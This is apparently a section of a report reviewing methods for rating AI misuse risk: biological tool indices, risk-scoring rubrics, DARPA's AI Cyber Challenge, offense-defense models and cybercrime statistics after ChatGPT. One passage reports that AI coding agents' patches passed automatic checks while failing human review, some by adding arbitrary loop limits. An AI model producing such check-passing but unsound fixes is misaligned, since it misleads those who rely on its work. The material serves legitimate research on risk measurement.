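*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that 23% of the highest-performing tools in the index had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. These percentages represent 13 of 57 tools and eight of those 13. The researchers also chose the 57 partly to cover different tasks and types of tool, so the 23% is not an estimate of how common dangerous tools are among the 1,131, or even among the 367.

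### How the combining rule changes the ranking

The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as the ratings themselves. Suppose assessors score three tools from 1 to 5 on misuse-relevant capability and on availability. Tool A is powerful, but only a few vetted researchers can use it. Tool B is average in both respects. Tool C is weak, but anyone can download it.

| Tool | Capability | Availability | Average | Average with capability counted twice | Lower of the two scores |
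|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2 |

The most worrying tool is C on a simple average, A if capability counts twice, and B if the lower score decides. If assessors rate a tool Red when its simple average is at least 3.5, only C is Red, but all three are Red if the cutoff is 3.

Taking the lower score makes sense if an attacker needs both a capable tool and access to it, since a shortfall in either would stop the attack. The expected-harm formula multiplies its terms for a similar reason. Giving more weight to capability makes sense for a government planning several years ahead, because the developer could make tool A public overnight. Both choices are defensible, so researchers who publish a ranking should also show how it changes under other reasonable rules.

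### Scoring benefits as well as risks

*Risk Evaluation for Identification and Intervention in Dual Use Research of Concern* (Jones, DeMenno and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that scores protective benefits alongside risks. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, developed it for agencies that fund research on dangerous pathogens. An agency enters all the proposed projects together, along with the safety measures it could pay for and its budget. The model then searches for combinations that offer the most benefit for the least risk.

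In the test case, a hypothetical agency has $7 million to spend on six projects. The projects cover two bird flu strains, H5N1 and H7N9, and RSV, a common respiratory virus. A "typical" laboratory in a developing country and an "advanced" one in an industrialized country each propose one project per virus.

Sandia's experts scored each project from 1 to 3 for its value in developing treatments, and separately for diagnostic tests. They also scored three risks: that someone inhales the virus, that it escapes into the environment, and that the laboratory loses custody of it, for example through theft. The score for each of the two accident risks was its likelihood multiplied by its consequence. The experts assumed each accident risk was twice as important as loss of custody.

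The last two columns of the table are sums of the published risk scores before any extra safety measures, first with the experts' weights and then with equal weights.

| Project | Laboratory | Benefit (treatments + tests) | Inhalation | Escape | Loss of custody | Total, accidents count double | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 | Typical | 3 + 3 | 8.99 | 6.89 | 8.70 | 40.5 | 24.6 |
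| H5N1 | Advanced | 3 + 3 | 5.72 | 5.68 | 3.48 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| H7N9 | Typical | 2 + 2 | 4.77 | 3.66 | 4.62 | 21.5 | 13.1 |
| H7N9 | Advanced | 2 + 2 | 3.04 | 3.02 | 1.85 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
| RSV | Typical | 2 + 1 | 3.01 | 2.30 | 2.91 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| RSV | Advanced | 2 + 1 | 1.91 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

With the experts' weights, H7N9 research in the advanced laboratory scores as riskier than RSV research in the typical one (14.0 versus 13.5). With equal weights, the RSV project is riskier (8.2 versus 7.9). The ranking switches when loss of custody counts for about 70% as much as each accident risk. Two officials who accept the same scores could therefore rank the projects differently if one worries mainly about terrorism and the other mainly about accidents. The RSV project is also riskier if the three risk scores are multiplied instead of added.

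The benefit scores are even more sensitive to the choice of numbers. Dividing the first total by the benefit points is a simple way to compare each project's risk with its value. In the advanced laboratory, RSV research has 2.9 units of risk per point of benefit, H7N9 has 3.5 and H5N1 has 4.4, so H5N1 looks like the worst choice. If the experts had scored the same three levels of benefit as 1, 3 and 9, the figures would be 2.2 for RSV, 2.3 for H7N9 and 1.5 for H5N1, and H5N1 would look like the best choice. The three-point scale shows that the experts considered H5N1 research more valuable than RSV research, but not how much more.

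The model by Jones and colleagues can avoid some of this difficulty by finding a set of funding plans, called a Pareto frontier, in which any plan that is better than another on one measure is worse on some other measure. In the test case, it found 25 such plans, ranging from cheap, low-risk plans with little benefit to expensive ones with more risk and more benefit. One fairly balanced plan funds five of the six projects, leaving out H7N9 research in the advanced laboratory.

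An official can then compare real options without choosing weights beforehand. But choosing a plan still implies a judgment about how much risk a given benefit is worth. The official also cannot tell from the frontier whether a plan would prevent more harm than it causes, because 26 units of risk cannot be subtracted from 6 points of benefit. That would take a full risk-benefit study that measures both in the same unit, such as lives.

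### Checking the ratings

The Sandia test case has one score for each item and no measure of how far the experts agreed, so it doesn't show whether the ratings are reliable. Outsiders can't check the index by rating the same tools, because the researchers did not name them. For *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) wanted to study how the tools in the index are regulated, but had to compile a substitute list from public databases. Keeping the names secret is reasonable, since a list of the most dangerous tools could help attackers. The index's researchers could still have two assessors rate each tool independently and publish how often the two agreed.

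Such a figure would need careful reading. About half of the 57 tools needed no immediate action, a quarter were Amber and slightly less than a quarter were Red. Two assessors who handed out ratings at random in those proportions would agree on about 38% of tools. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the assessors agreed on 70% of tools, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among similar people may also be weak evidence that others would agree. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) describe their method for RAND as transparent and repeatable, and suggest using it with a broader variety of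 experts.

Checking ratings against real attacks or accidents is much harder. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of past incidents makes validation difficult, so they had experts review the model's data and assumptions. This can catch careless errors but not mistaken beliefs that the experts share. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* sorts biological AI into risk tiers by capability, accessibility and possible consequences, and presents the tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not as a validated scoring system.

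Demonstrations of what the tools can do are more common than attacks, so researchers could check ratings against those instead. Zakaria describes two. Microsoft researchers showed that some AI-generated protein sequences could get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders, which prompted improvements to the software. Another group used AI to design the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, then made working viruses from them. If assessors rated tools before such demonstrations, others could later check whether the highly rated tools were the ones that produced them. This would test the capability ratings, but not whether anyone would use the tools to cause harm.

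### How applicants and developers can improve their scores

An applicant to an agency using Sandia's model could improve its score very cheaply. The model reduces a risk according to the formula

remaining risk = original risk × e^(−r)

where r is the sum of the ratings for all the safety measures the project adopts. For H5N1 research in the typical laboratory, the original loss-of-custody score is 8.70. A security station in the lobby, regular security updates and a system for keeping track of materials cost $20,500 together and have a rating of about 1.35 each. Adding all three gives an r of 4.06, so the score falls by 98% to 0.15. The advanced laboratory starts at 3.48.

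The measures might be worth having, but the estimated 98% risk reduction isn't credible. Jones and colleagues describe the ratings for security measures as notional. The formula also assumes that each of the three measures removes about 74% of the remaining risk, even if all three would stop the same thieves and none would stop a trusted employee. An agency could limit this problem by capping the reduction for each type of threat and inspecting laboratories to check that the measures are in place.

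A rubric can also discourage precautions against risks it leaves out. In the test case, the two accident scores cover inhalation and escape into the environment. Gloves, goggles and gowns cost $25,000 each and reduce neither score, so an applicant who wanted the best score for the least money would skip this protection against infection by touch.

The developer of an AI tool could restrict access until assessors have rated it and then release it publicly. A tool's description can also affect its rating. RAND plans to replace the one-time index with a continuously updated observatory, in which a language model will read technical descriptions of new tools and help choose which ones experts review. A developer could therefore try to avoid review by describing only medical uses. RAND also plans a calculator that will let developers estimate their own tool's risk from its characteristics and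 how they plan to release it. Someone could enter different answers until the result looked reassuring, although RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

Trying different answers could also help if it persuaded a developer to add real safeguards, which are currently rare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any.

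Relying on published evidence also gives developers a reason not to test their tools for dangerous abilities, because publishing the results can give assessors grounds for a high risk rating. Assessors could reduce this incentive by following up when evidence is missing, instead of assuming the risk is low, and by repeating the rating whenever a developer changes who can use the tool.

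## How defensive-technology funders judge offense and defense

Most biosecurity rubrics score how much harm a technology could do, but funders of defensive technology also have to judge whether a project will protect people more than it helps attackers. Some of them base their goals on d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration, which is closely related to differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the idea in a November 2023 essay and expanded on it in January 2025, according to *d/acc Market Map* (2026), a guide from the funding platform Gitcoin. He wants people to speed up technologies that favor defense over offense and that spread power instead of concentrating it.

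### Funders that name defense as their aim

Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, announced a "def/acc" program in May 2024. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) lists themes such as detecting pandemics and helping governments stop terrorists who have powerful cyber tools, but it gives no scoring scheme or test for whether a product is defensive. Clifford calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", which is plausible for vaccines but less so for software that finds security flaws.

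Owocki (2026), in *d/acc Ecosystem*, written for Gitcoin, proposes five criteria for judging defensive technologies:

- **Threat model:** which threat the technology protects against, and how severe and likely that threat is.
- **Defense-offense ratio:** whether the technology mainly strengthens defense or also gives attackers meaningful help.
- **Distribution:** whether it is affordable, open source and usable by non-experts.
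- **Resilience:** whether it makes systems less dependent on any single part.
- **Retroactive evidence:** whether it has already reduced harm.

The criteria have no weights or points, and the second is vague about dual-use technologies, where funders most need guidance. Owocki considers vaccination and water purification easy to judge, but says only that dual-use technologies need a "more nuanced assessment". He lists encryption as favoring defense but also uses it as an example of a dual-use technology, because it protects criminals as well as dissidents.

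The distribution criterion can also mislead funders. An open-source tool would score well on it, but the 2025 index of biological AI tools treated easy availability as a reason for concern. Wide access is good for a vaccine but may be bad for a tool that finds flaws in hospital software. A funder would therefore have to estimate a tool's defense-offense ratio before knowing whether to reward distribution.

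### An explicit score: the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, published an exact formula for its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours on software containing 63 known flaws, most of them planted by the organizers. DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025) gives these values:

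| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that reliably crashes the program, proving a flaw | Up to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and passes the tests | Up to 6 |
| Correct verdict on whether a reported flaw is real | Up to 1 |
| Correct link between a proof, a patch and a report of the same flaw | Up to 7, or the same number lost if the link is wrong |

The values fall steadily to half by the deadline. DARPA then multiplies the total for each software project by

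accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's submissions that are accurate. A team with 90% accuracy loses almost nothing, one with 50% loses about 6%, and one with 20% loses 41%.

A team that proves a flaw immediately, patches it and links the two earns 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, while a team that only proves the flaw earns 2. The weights strongly favor repair, which fits DARPA's aim of helping open-source maintainers.

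Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final in *SoK*, using the organizers' data. The group includes a member of the winning team, Team Atlanta, and staff of a company that helped run the contest. The table gives their breakdown of the scores after accuracy penalties.

| Team | Finding flaws | Patching | Judging reports | Linking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
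| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

If DARPA had scored teams only on finding flaws, 42-b3yond-6ug would have come second instead of sixth. The ranking is not a clean measure of skill, because a bug in the team's submission system caused its low patching score. Several other systems stopped working partway through, which is one reason for Team Atlanta's large lead. Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy rule and would otherwise have finished second. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists prizes of $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third.

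The points for patches reward defensive work, but the skill of finding flaws is just as useful to attackers. An input that crashes a program is often the first step toward an attack, although a working attack usually takes more. The finalists have released their systems' code, so an attacker could run the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could help people build malicious tools, but argue that the systems also repair software, so defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. During the final, the systems found 25 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 12. The organizers are reporting all 25 to the software's maintainers so they can fix the rest, whereas a criminal with the same system would keep the flaws secret.

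### When more investment helps the attacker, and then the defender

DARPA scored what teams did with their systems. Some funders would like a score for the technology itself, such as a rating of how far automated flaw-finding favors defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give a reason to doubt that any fixed rating could be right. In their model, an attacker and a defender search the same software, which has N flaws. If each side's effort equals the number of flaws it finds, the attacker can expect to know of

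A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed, where A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's. The attacker finds A flaws, and the chance that the defender missed any one of them is (N − D)/N.

The table shows the result for software with 10 flaws when both sides make the same effort. The second column uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that defenders fix every flaw they find. The third column uses a modified model in which defenders fix only half, which is close to the 12 out of 25 in DARPA's final.

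| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's usable flaws, if defenders fix all they find | If defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose a new AI tool doubles the number of flaws each side finds, and harm rises with the number of usable flaws. If each side used to find two, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 1.6 to 2.4, so the tool raises risk. If each used to find four, the number falls from 2.4 to 1.6, so the tool lowers risk. The same doubling can therefore raise or lower risk, depending on how many flaws the two sides were already finding.

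Garfinkel and Dafoe explain this by the gaps in a defender's coverage. When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it discovers. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has little left to exploit. They compare this to a border wall. A complete wall is much more than twice as useful as one that covers half the border, because attackers can go around the shorter one. They expect the same pattern in ground invasions and perhaps in drone swarm attacks, but think missile defense is unlikely to meet the model's conditions. Clifford gives missile defense as an example of a technology that could prevent a nuclear catastrophe.

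The third column shows that defenders need to fix flaws as well as find them. If they fix only half of what they find, the attacker keeps gaining until both sides have found everything, and the advantage never shifts to the defender. The share fixed, 12 out of 25, is a rough guide, because maintainers could fix other flaws after the six-day contest, while slow installation of patches would lower the real share at first.

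The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. Dropping these assumptions could change its answer in opposite directions. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would favor the defender. If developers keep adding flaws, defenders may never find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous, and expect it to favor defenders decisively only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

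### Whether there is one balance to measure

Scholars have often defined the offense-defense balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This definition assumes that the ratio is the same at every level of spending, but in the 10-flaw model the ratio changes. If defenders fix every flaw they find, an attacker who wants one usable flaw needs 40% as much effort as the defender when the defender finds five flaws, and 111% as much when the defender finds nine.

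Garfinkel and Dafoe also argue that it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting, in what way and for what purpose. A tool that finds software flaws might help a large bank more than the thieves who target it, but help the same thieves more when they target a small clinic that rarely updates its software. On this view, a single score for "AI in cybersecurity" would average cases where AI helps defenders more with cases where it helps attackers more.

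Withers (2025) is more optimistic in *Tipping the Scales*, published by the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security). Withers agrees that the balance between offense and defense varies from tool to tool, but argues that people can measure it for each tool and influence it through decisions about research and release, such as whether defenders get a powerful tool before the public does.

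Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far, partly because most automated security tools are cheap to run. The most capable AI models cost much more, and a defender may have to check everything while an attacker can choose a few targets. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs and an attacker examines 10 of them. At $1 per program, the company spends $1,000 and the attacker $10, which both can easily afford. At $10,000 per program, the company would need $10 million, which many companies could not pay, and the attacker would need $100,000, which a well-funded criminal group might have. The cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly, so a measurement of who benefits could be out of date within a year.

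Withers asks whether a powerful tool finds every flaw that a weaker one finds, which researchers could test by experiment. If it does, defenders with the best tools have less to fear from attackers with older ones. DARPA's final provides some evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary program, without any AI, that tests software with many varied inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 known flaws. The finalists' systems found 22 that it missed, but they also missed some that it found, mostly because of engineering problems. In 2025, an attacker with a free tool could still have found flaws that the most advanced systems overlooked.

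The two positions are compatible if each measurement is reported with the conditions under which it was made. A test could show that a particular tool favors a particular kind of defender at a stated level of spending, and testers could repeat it at higher and lower levels. A set of results would be less convenient for funders than a single score, but it would show them where the advantage shifts between defense and offense.

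### How applicants can present dual-use work as defensive

An applicant could truthfully call a tool defensive even if it finds flaws but cannot repair them, since security teams use such tools every day. Under Owocki's criteria, the applicant could describe a serious threat, promise to release the code and argue that the tool makes systems more resilient. None of this would show whether attackers gain more than defenders. A funder without published criteria would have even less to check the application against.

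Checking results later would help, but it is unclear how often funders do so. Gitcoin complains that nobody has vetted which d/acc projects deliver on their defensive claims, but it bases this on its own assessment rather than an audit, and it wants to do the vetting itself. Some funders outside the d/acc movement do check results. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, for example, describes a fund that links its payments to measurable security outcomes.

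Some of the measures funders use are closer to harm prevented than others. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) reports that its ETH Rangers program for independent security researchers recovered or froze more than $5.8 million, reported or cataloged more than 785 flaws and similar findings, and reached over 209,000 views and users. The dollar figure comes closest to measuring harm prevented, although some of the money is only frozen. Researchers could raise the count of findings by reporting trivial flaws, and the number of views and users shows little about safety.

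DARPA made its score harder to manipulate by testing each patch against the crash-causing inputs that all the teams and the organizers had found for that flaw. It also banned patches that hide a flaw instead of fixing it, for example by removing a whole function, but admitted that it could not rule out loopholes. Bad patches can pass the tests even without deliberate manipulation. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two AI coding agents, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, although all of them had passed the automatic checks. Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit without correcting the error that caused it.

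A funder could hold back part of each grant until independent reviewers confirm that the funded tool works and that maintainers have adopted its fixes. The reviewers could also use the tool as an attacker would and report how much it helped. Owocki favors paying for proven results, but this works better for software than for rare disasters, because the developers of a pandemic warning system might wait decades for an outbreak that shows whether it works.

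## Cybercrime reports before and after ChatGPT

Pandemics are too rare to measure AI's effect by counting them, but cybercrime happens every day and several websites collect reports of it. Researchers can therefore compare the number of reports before and after the release of an AI system. In principle, this has an advantage over laboratory trials and forecasts, because the amount of real crime reflects whatever both attackers and defenders have gained from AI.

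Luu and Samuel (2025) analyzed total cybercrime reports using an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a quantity before and after a dated event, in this case the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Counting only crimes committed with AI would be more direct, but ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that no reliable marker distinguishes AI-written malware from human-written malware.

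Luu and Samuel analyzed reports from two services. AbuseIPDB collects reports of malicious activity from IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Website and network administrators submit these reports and can connect their security software to the service. The researchers gathered 464,190,074 of them, dated January 1, 2022 to October 29, 2023. They also gathered 281,115 reports, dated January 1, 2021 to October 10, 2023, from Chainabuse, a website where the public reports cryptocurrency scams. Reports to both services jumped after ChatGPT's release, and Luu and Samuel take this as support for their hypothesis that public access to generative AI increases cybercrime.

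### The regression equation

They fitted this equation to the weekly counts:

reports = β₀ + β₁T + β₂D + β₃W + error

T is the number of weeks since the data began. D is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterward. W is the number of weeks since the release, and is 0 before it. The four coefficients describe two straight lines, one for each period.

| Coefficient | Meaning | AbuseIPDB (95% interval) | Chainabuse (95% interval) |
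|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Weekly reports at the start | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| β₁ | Weekly change before the release | +14,110 (−454 to 28,700) | +4.2 (1.3 to 7.2) |
| β₂ | Immediate jump at the release | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | +722 (416 to 1,028) |
| β₃ | Change in the slope after the release | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,961) | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) |

The baseline is the first line extended past the release, β₀ + β₁T, which assumes that without ChatGPT the earlier trend would have continued. The estimated effect in any later week is the gap between the two lines:

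gap = β₂ + β₃W

For example, ten weeks after the release is about week 57 of the AbuseIPDB data. The old trend predicts 3,931,000 + 57 × 14,110, or about 4.7 million reports. The second line is higher by 1,120,000 − 10 × 16,670, or about 950,000, which puts it at about 5.7 million.

Both jumps are statistically significant (P below 0.001). The later change in slope is significant for Chainabuse (P = 0.044) but not for AbuseIPDB (P = 0.079).

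### The shrinking gap

Luu and Samuel call the later decline in AbuseIPDB reports "trivial" because 16,670 is tiny compared with 1.12 million. But the jump happens once and the decline repeats every week. The data run for about 47 weeks after the release, and by then the gap has shrunk to

1,120,000 − 47 × 16,670 ≈ 336,500

Reports were 24% above the old trend when ChatGPT was released but only 6% above it at the end of the 47 weeks, so about 70% of the estimated effect had disappeared. The estimated total over the whole period after the release is about 34 million extra reports, compared with about 53 million if the initial jump had lasted.

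The gap may not have shrunk, since β₃ could be zero. The size of the gap at the end is even more uncertain, because estimating it requires extending the old trend almost a year past the data used to fit it. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 million to +1.3 million. So the model provides good evidence that reports were above the trend just after the release, but cannot show whether they were still above it eleven months later.

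Chainabuse reports followed a different pattern. They were about 76% above the old trend at ChatGPT's release, and 45 weeks later the gap had grown to about 1,180 reports a week. The old trend predicts about 1,140 reports a week by then, so the total was slightly more than double the trend.

### What the robustness checks settle

A busy week for cybercrime is usually followed by another busy week. This autocorrelation makes estimates from an ordinary regression look more precise than they are, because the regression treats each week as independent. Luu and Samuel therefore repeated both analyses with an ARIMA model, which allows part of one week's error to carry over into the next. They estimate that about 60% carries over in the AbuseIPDB data. With that much carryover, 95 weeks provide about as much information about an average as 24 independent weeks would.

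| Later change in slope | Main model | ARIMA model |
|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB | −16,670 (P = 0.079) | −16,670 (P = 0.404) |
| Chainabuse | +10.2 (P = 0.044) | +13.6 (P = 0.263) |

The jumps remained significant in the second model. For AbuseIPDB the estimate was still 1,120,000, with a wider interval of 518,000 to 1,720,000. For Chainabuse, where the second model also accounted for the price of Bitcoin, the jump was 700 a week, with an interval of 58 to 1,342. The continued growth in Chainabuse reports, which Luu and Samuel present as a second finding, did not remain significant, although they report that their findings did.

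The four AbuseIPDB coefficients in the appendix are also identical to those in the main table. This is unusual because a model that allows for autocorrelation weights the weeks differently, which normally changes the estimates slightly.

These checks make it unlikely that the jumps come only from ignoring autocorrelation, but they cannot show what caused the jumps. Neither main model has a comparison series of reports that ChatGPT could not have affected but that would have responded to the same holidays, news and changes in reporting. Some other studies have stronger comparisons. Luu and Samuel warn readers to be cautious about inferring causality.

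### Changes in who reports

The number of reports depends on how many attacks happen and what share of them people notice and report. Suppose a service receives reports of 10% of all attacks. If new users or better detection software raise that share to 12.4%, reports go up by 24%, the size of the AbuseIPDB jump, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Defensive AI could have the same effect. A company that used it to detect attacks might suffer less harm but send in more reports, which would appear in the regression as an increase in cybercrime.

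AbuseIPDB's history is also hard to reconstruct because the service publishes only the most recent 30 days. Luu and Samuel rebuilt the series from copies saved in an online archive and note that the weekly counts fluctuated much more after November 2022. Attackers may have become more erratic, but the change could also come from a few large contributors joining or leaving, or from gaps in the archive.

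The problem is worse for Chainabuse, because the website did not exist for the first 16 months of the series. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments for banks and police, runs the site. Its *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022) dates the launch to May 18, 2022, with "hundreds of reports" available. The earlier reports must have come from elsewhere, most likely BitcoinAbuse, an older site for reporting Bitcoin addresses. TRM Labs (2023) announced on October 11, 2023, the day after the study's data end, that it had acquired BitcoinAbuse and combined all the earlier reports into one platform.

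The series therefore probably starts with one website's users and ends with another's. The newer site was growing, as new sites do, and by October 2023 it was receiving thousands of reports a week. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen et al., 2024) reports that BitcoinAbuse began redirecting its users to Chainabuse in early June 2023, in the middle of the period after ChatGPT's release.

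Data from Gomez and colleagues also suggest that the baseline is too low. They collected BitcoinAbuse reports and estimated what share of each year's total they had. Their figures imply that BitcoinAbuse alone received about 1,050 reports a week in 2021 and 1,290 a week in 2022, while Luu and Samuel's line for the whole period before the release averages about 740 a week. If Luu and Samuel's series is missing 400 or more reports a week from before the release but few from after it, that would explain more than half of the jump of 722 reports a week. BitcoinAbuse did not check submissions, so TRM Labs may have removed junk when it combined the databases, but then the earlier and later counts would follow different rules.

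The published Chainabuse results also fail an arithmetic check. In a regression of this form, the fitted weekly values have to add up to the actual total. The Chainabuse coefficients give about 164,000 reports over 145 weeks, but the stated total is 281,115. Either the regression left out many of the reports or one of the published figures is wrong. The AbuseIPDB coefficients give about 472 million against a stated 464 million, a difference that partial weeks could explain.

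Mukherjee and Moore, in *Unicorns in the Wild West*, studied the same website and obtained 198,000 reports for 2018 to 2024, far fewer than Luu and Samuel obtained for a period of less than three years. Mukherjee and Moore mention an occasional dip in 2022, which they attribute to disrupted reporting. If reporting was disrupted in the months before ChatGPT and then recovered, the recovery would appear as a jump in the equation.

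### What a report says about harm

Even an accurate count of reports would be a poor measure of harm, because it includes attempts that failed. In the formula N × P × h, the count is closest to N, the number of attempts. Gomez and colleagues found that BitcoinAbuse reports could describe a real loss, a blackmail email that the recipient ignored, or no abuse at all. Three of the site's six categories, including ransomware, consisted mostly of spam. Some of that spam may be in the data used in later research. Ransomware makes up about 15% of the Chainabuse reports that Mukherjee and Moore sorted by type of crime, and nearly all of those reports concern Bitcoin.

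The damage also varies with the kind of crime. Gomez and colleagues examined cryptocurrency reports to the US Better Business Bureau, which does check submissions. They found that 61% of investment scam victims reported losing money, four times the rate for the next type. If AI led criminals to send fewer blackmail emails and run more investment scams, reports could fall while losses rose.

Measuring money would avoid this problem but create others. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) includes $8.7 billion in creditors' claims against FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in its total for 2022. It added them only after a court convicted the exchange's former chief executive of fraud. The claims raise the 2022 total, so comparing it with the 2023 total would make crime after ChatGPT look lower for a reason unrelated to AI. According to the report, its most recent total will probably rise as more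 evidence arrives, so the latest year in such a series tends to look better than it was.

### Other explanations for the timing

ChatGPT spread quickly, but its adoption took longer than a week. According to an account of the launch that Willison reproduces on his blog, the release was so low-key that many OpenAI employees did not notice it, although the company's president announced a million users within five days. By January 2023, it had 100 million monthly users, according to Wang et al. (2023). Criminals also adopted it early, and ThreatDown found experimental code on underground forums within a month.

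If ChatGPT increased crime in proportion to its use, reports should have risen gradually in the months after its release, giving a small β₂ and a large positive β₃. AbuseIPDB reports instead rose only at the start and may have declined afterward. Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more aware of AI scams and that defenses improved, but they did not test either idea. Chainabuse reports are closer to the expected pattern, but their immediate jump was as large as 71 weeks of the extra growth that followed.

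ChatGPT's release date is also a doubtful dividing line between the periods before and after generative AI became available. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, which could write emails and simple code, to developers without a waiting list a year earlier. Criminals with some technical skill already had access to such tools, though ChatGPT's release could still have mattered because it made them much easier to use.

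The AbuseIPDB data contain only one December, immediately after ChatGPT's release. If attacks or reports normally rise over the holidays, the regression could attribute part of that rise to ChatGPT, because the data include no earlier December for comparison. The Chainabuse data include one earlier December, which is better but still very little.

For cryptocurrency scams, the collapse of FTX is an obvious rival explanation. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Its customers lost access to their money, which could have led more of them to report fraud and made them targets for criminals who offer to recover lost funds for a fee. Gomez and colleagues found that these recovery scams had the highest median loss of any type, $1,700. FTX is unlikely to explain the AbuseIPDB jump, since its collapse gave people no reason to report more malicious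 IP addresses.

Controlling for Bitcoin's price does not remove the effect of FTX's collapse, which pushed the price down while it may have pushed reports up. Bitcoin may also be the wrong currency to control for. Mukherjee and Moore found more reported crime in months when Bitcoin's price was rising, but the relationship disappeared once they included Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Months in which Ethereum's price was rising had about 2,950 more reports, or roughly 680 more a week. That is close to the size of the Chainabuse jump, and Ethereum's price rose substantially in the first half of 2023. This is a reason to include Ethereum in the check, but it does not prove that Ethereum caused the increase, since their model explains only 20% of the variation in reports.

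### How the choice of date, window and dataset changes the sign

A regression will often find a jump at a date when nothing happened if something happened close to that date. Suppose reports stay at 100 a week for 44 weeks, then rise permanently to 120 because a large company starts reporting. A researcher who doesn't know this sets the event three weeks too late, at the release of an AI model, and fits a line to the 47 weeks of data on each side. The last three weeks before the supposed event are already high, so the line for the earlier period slopes upward. The regression therefore estimates an immediate jump of about 15 reports a week above that line, and the gap then shrinks by about 0.15 each week.

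Both numbers would be statistically significant, but neither would measure an effect of ChatGPT. The AbuseIPDB result has a similar pattern, a large jump followed by a shrinking gap. This similarity does not show that the real increase began before November 30, but rerunning the regression with false release dates in October and early November would help test that.

The choice of time window matters because the gap changes over time, and the choice of dataset matters because people move between reporting sites. The table shows results someone could report from the published figures.

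| Data | Comparison | Change in weekly reports |
|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB | Old trend, at the release | +24% |
| AbuseIPDB | Old trend, 47 weeks later | +6%, not distinguishable from zero |
| AbuseIPDB | Old trend, if both lines continue past March 2024 | Negative |
| Chainabuse | Old trend, at the release | +76% |
| Chainabuse | Old trend, 45 weeks later | +103% |
| BitcoinAbuse | 2022 average against January to early June 2023 | −51% |

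Reports of cryptocurrency scams doubled on Chainabuse and halved on BitcoinAbuse over almost the same months, although the two sites cover similar crimes. The fall at BitcoinAbuse probably reflects its users moving to Chainabuse, which is also one reason why Chainabuse grew. A campaigner or an AI company could therefore choose whichever site supported its position and still be citing real reports.

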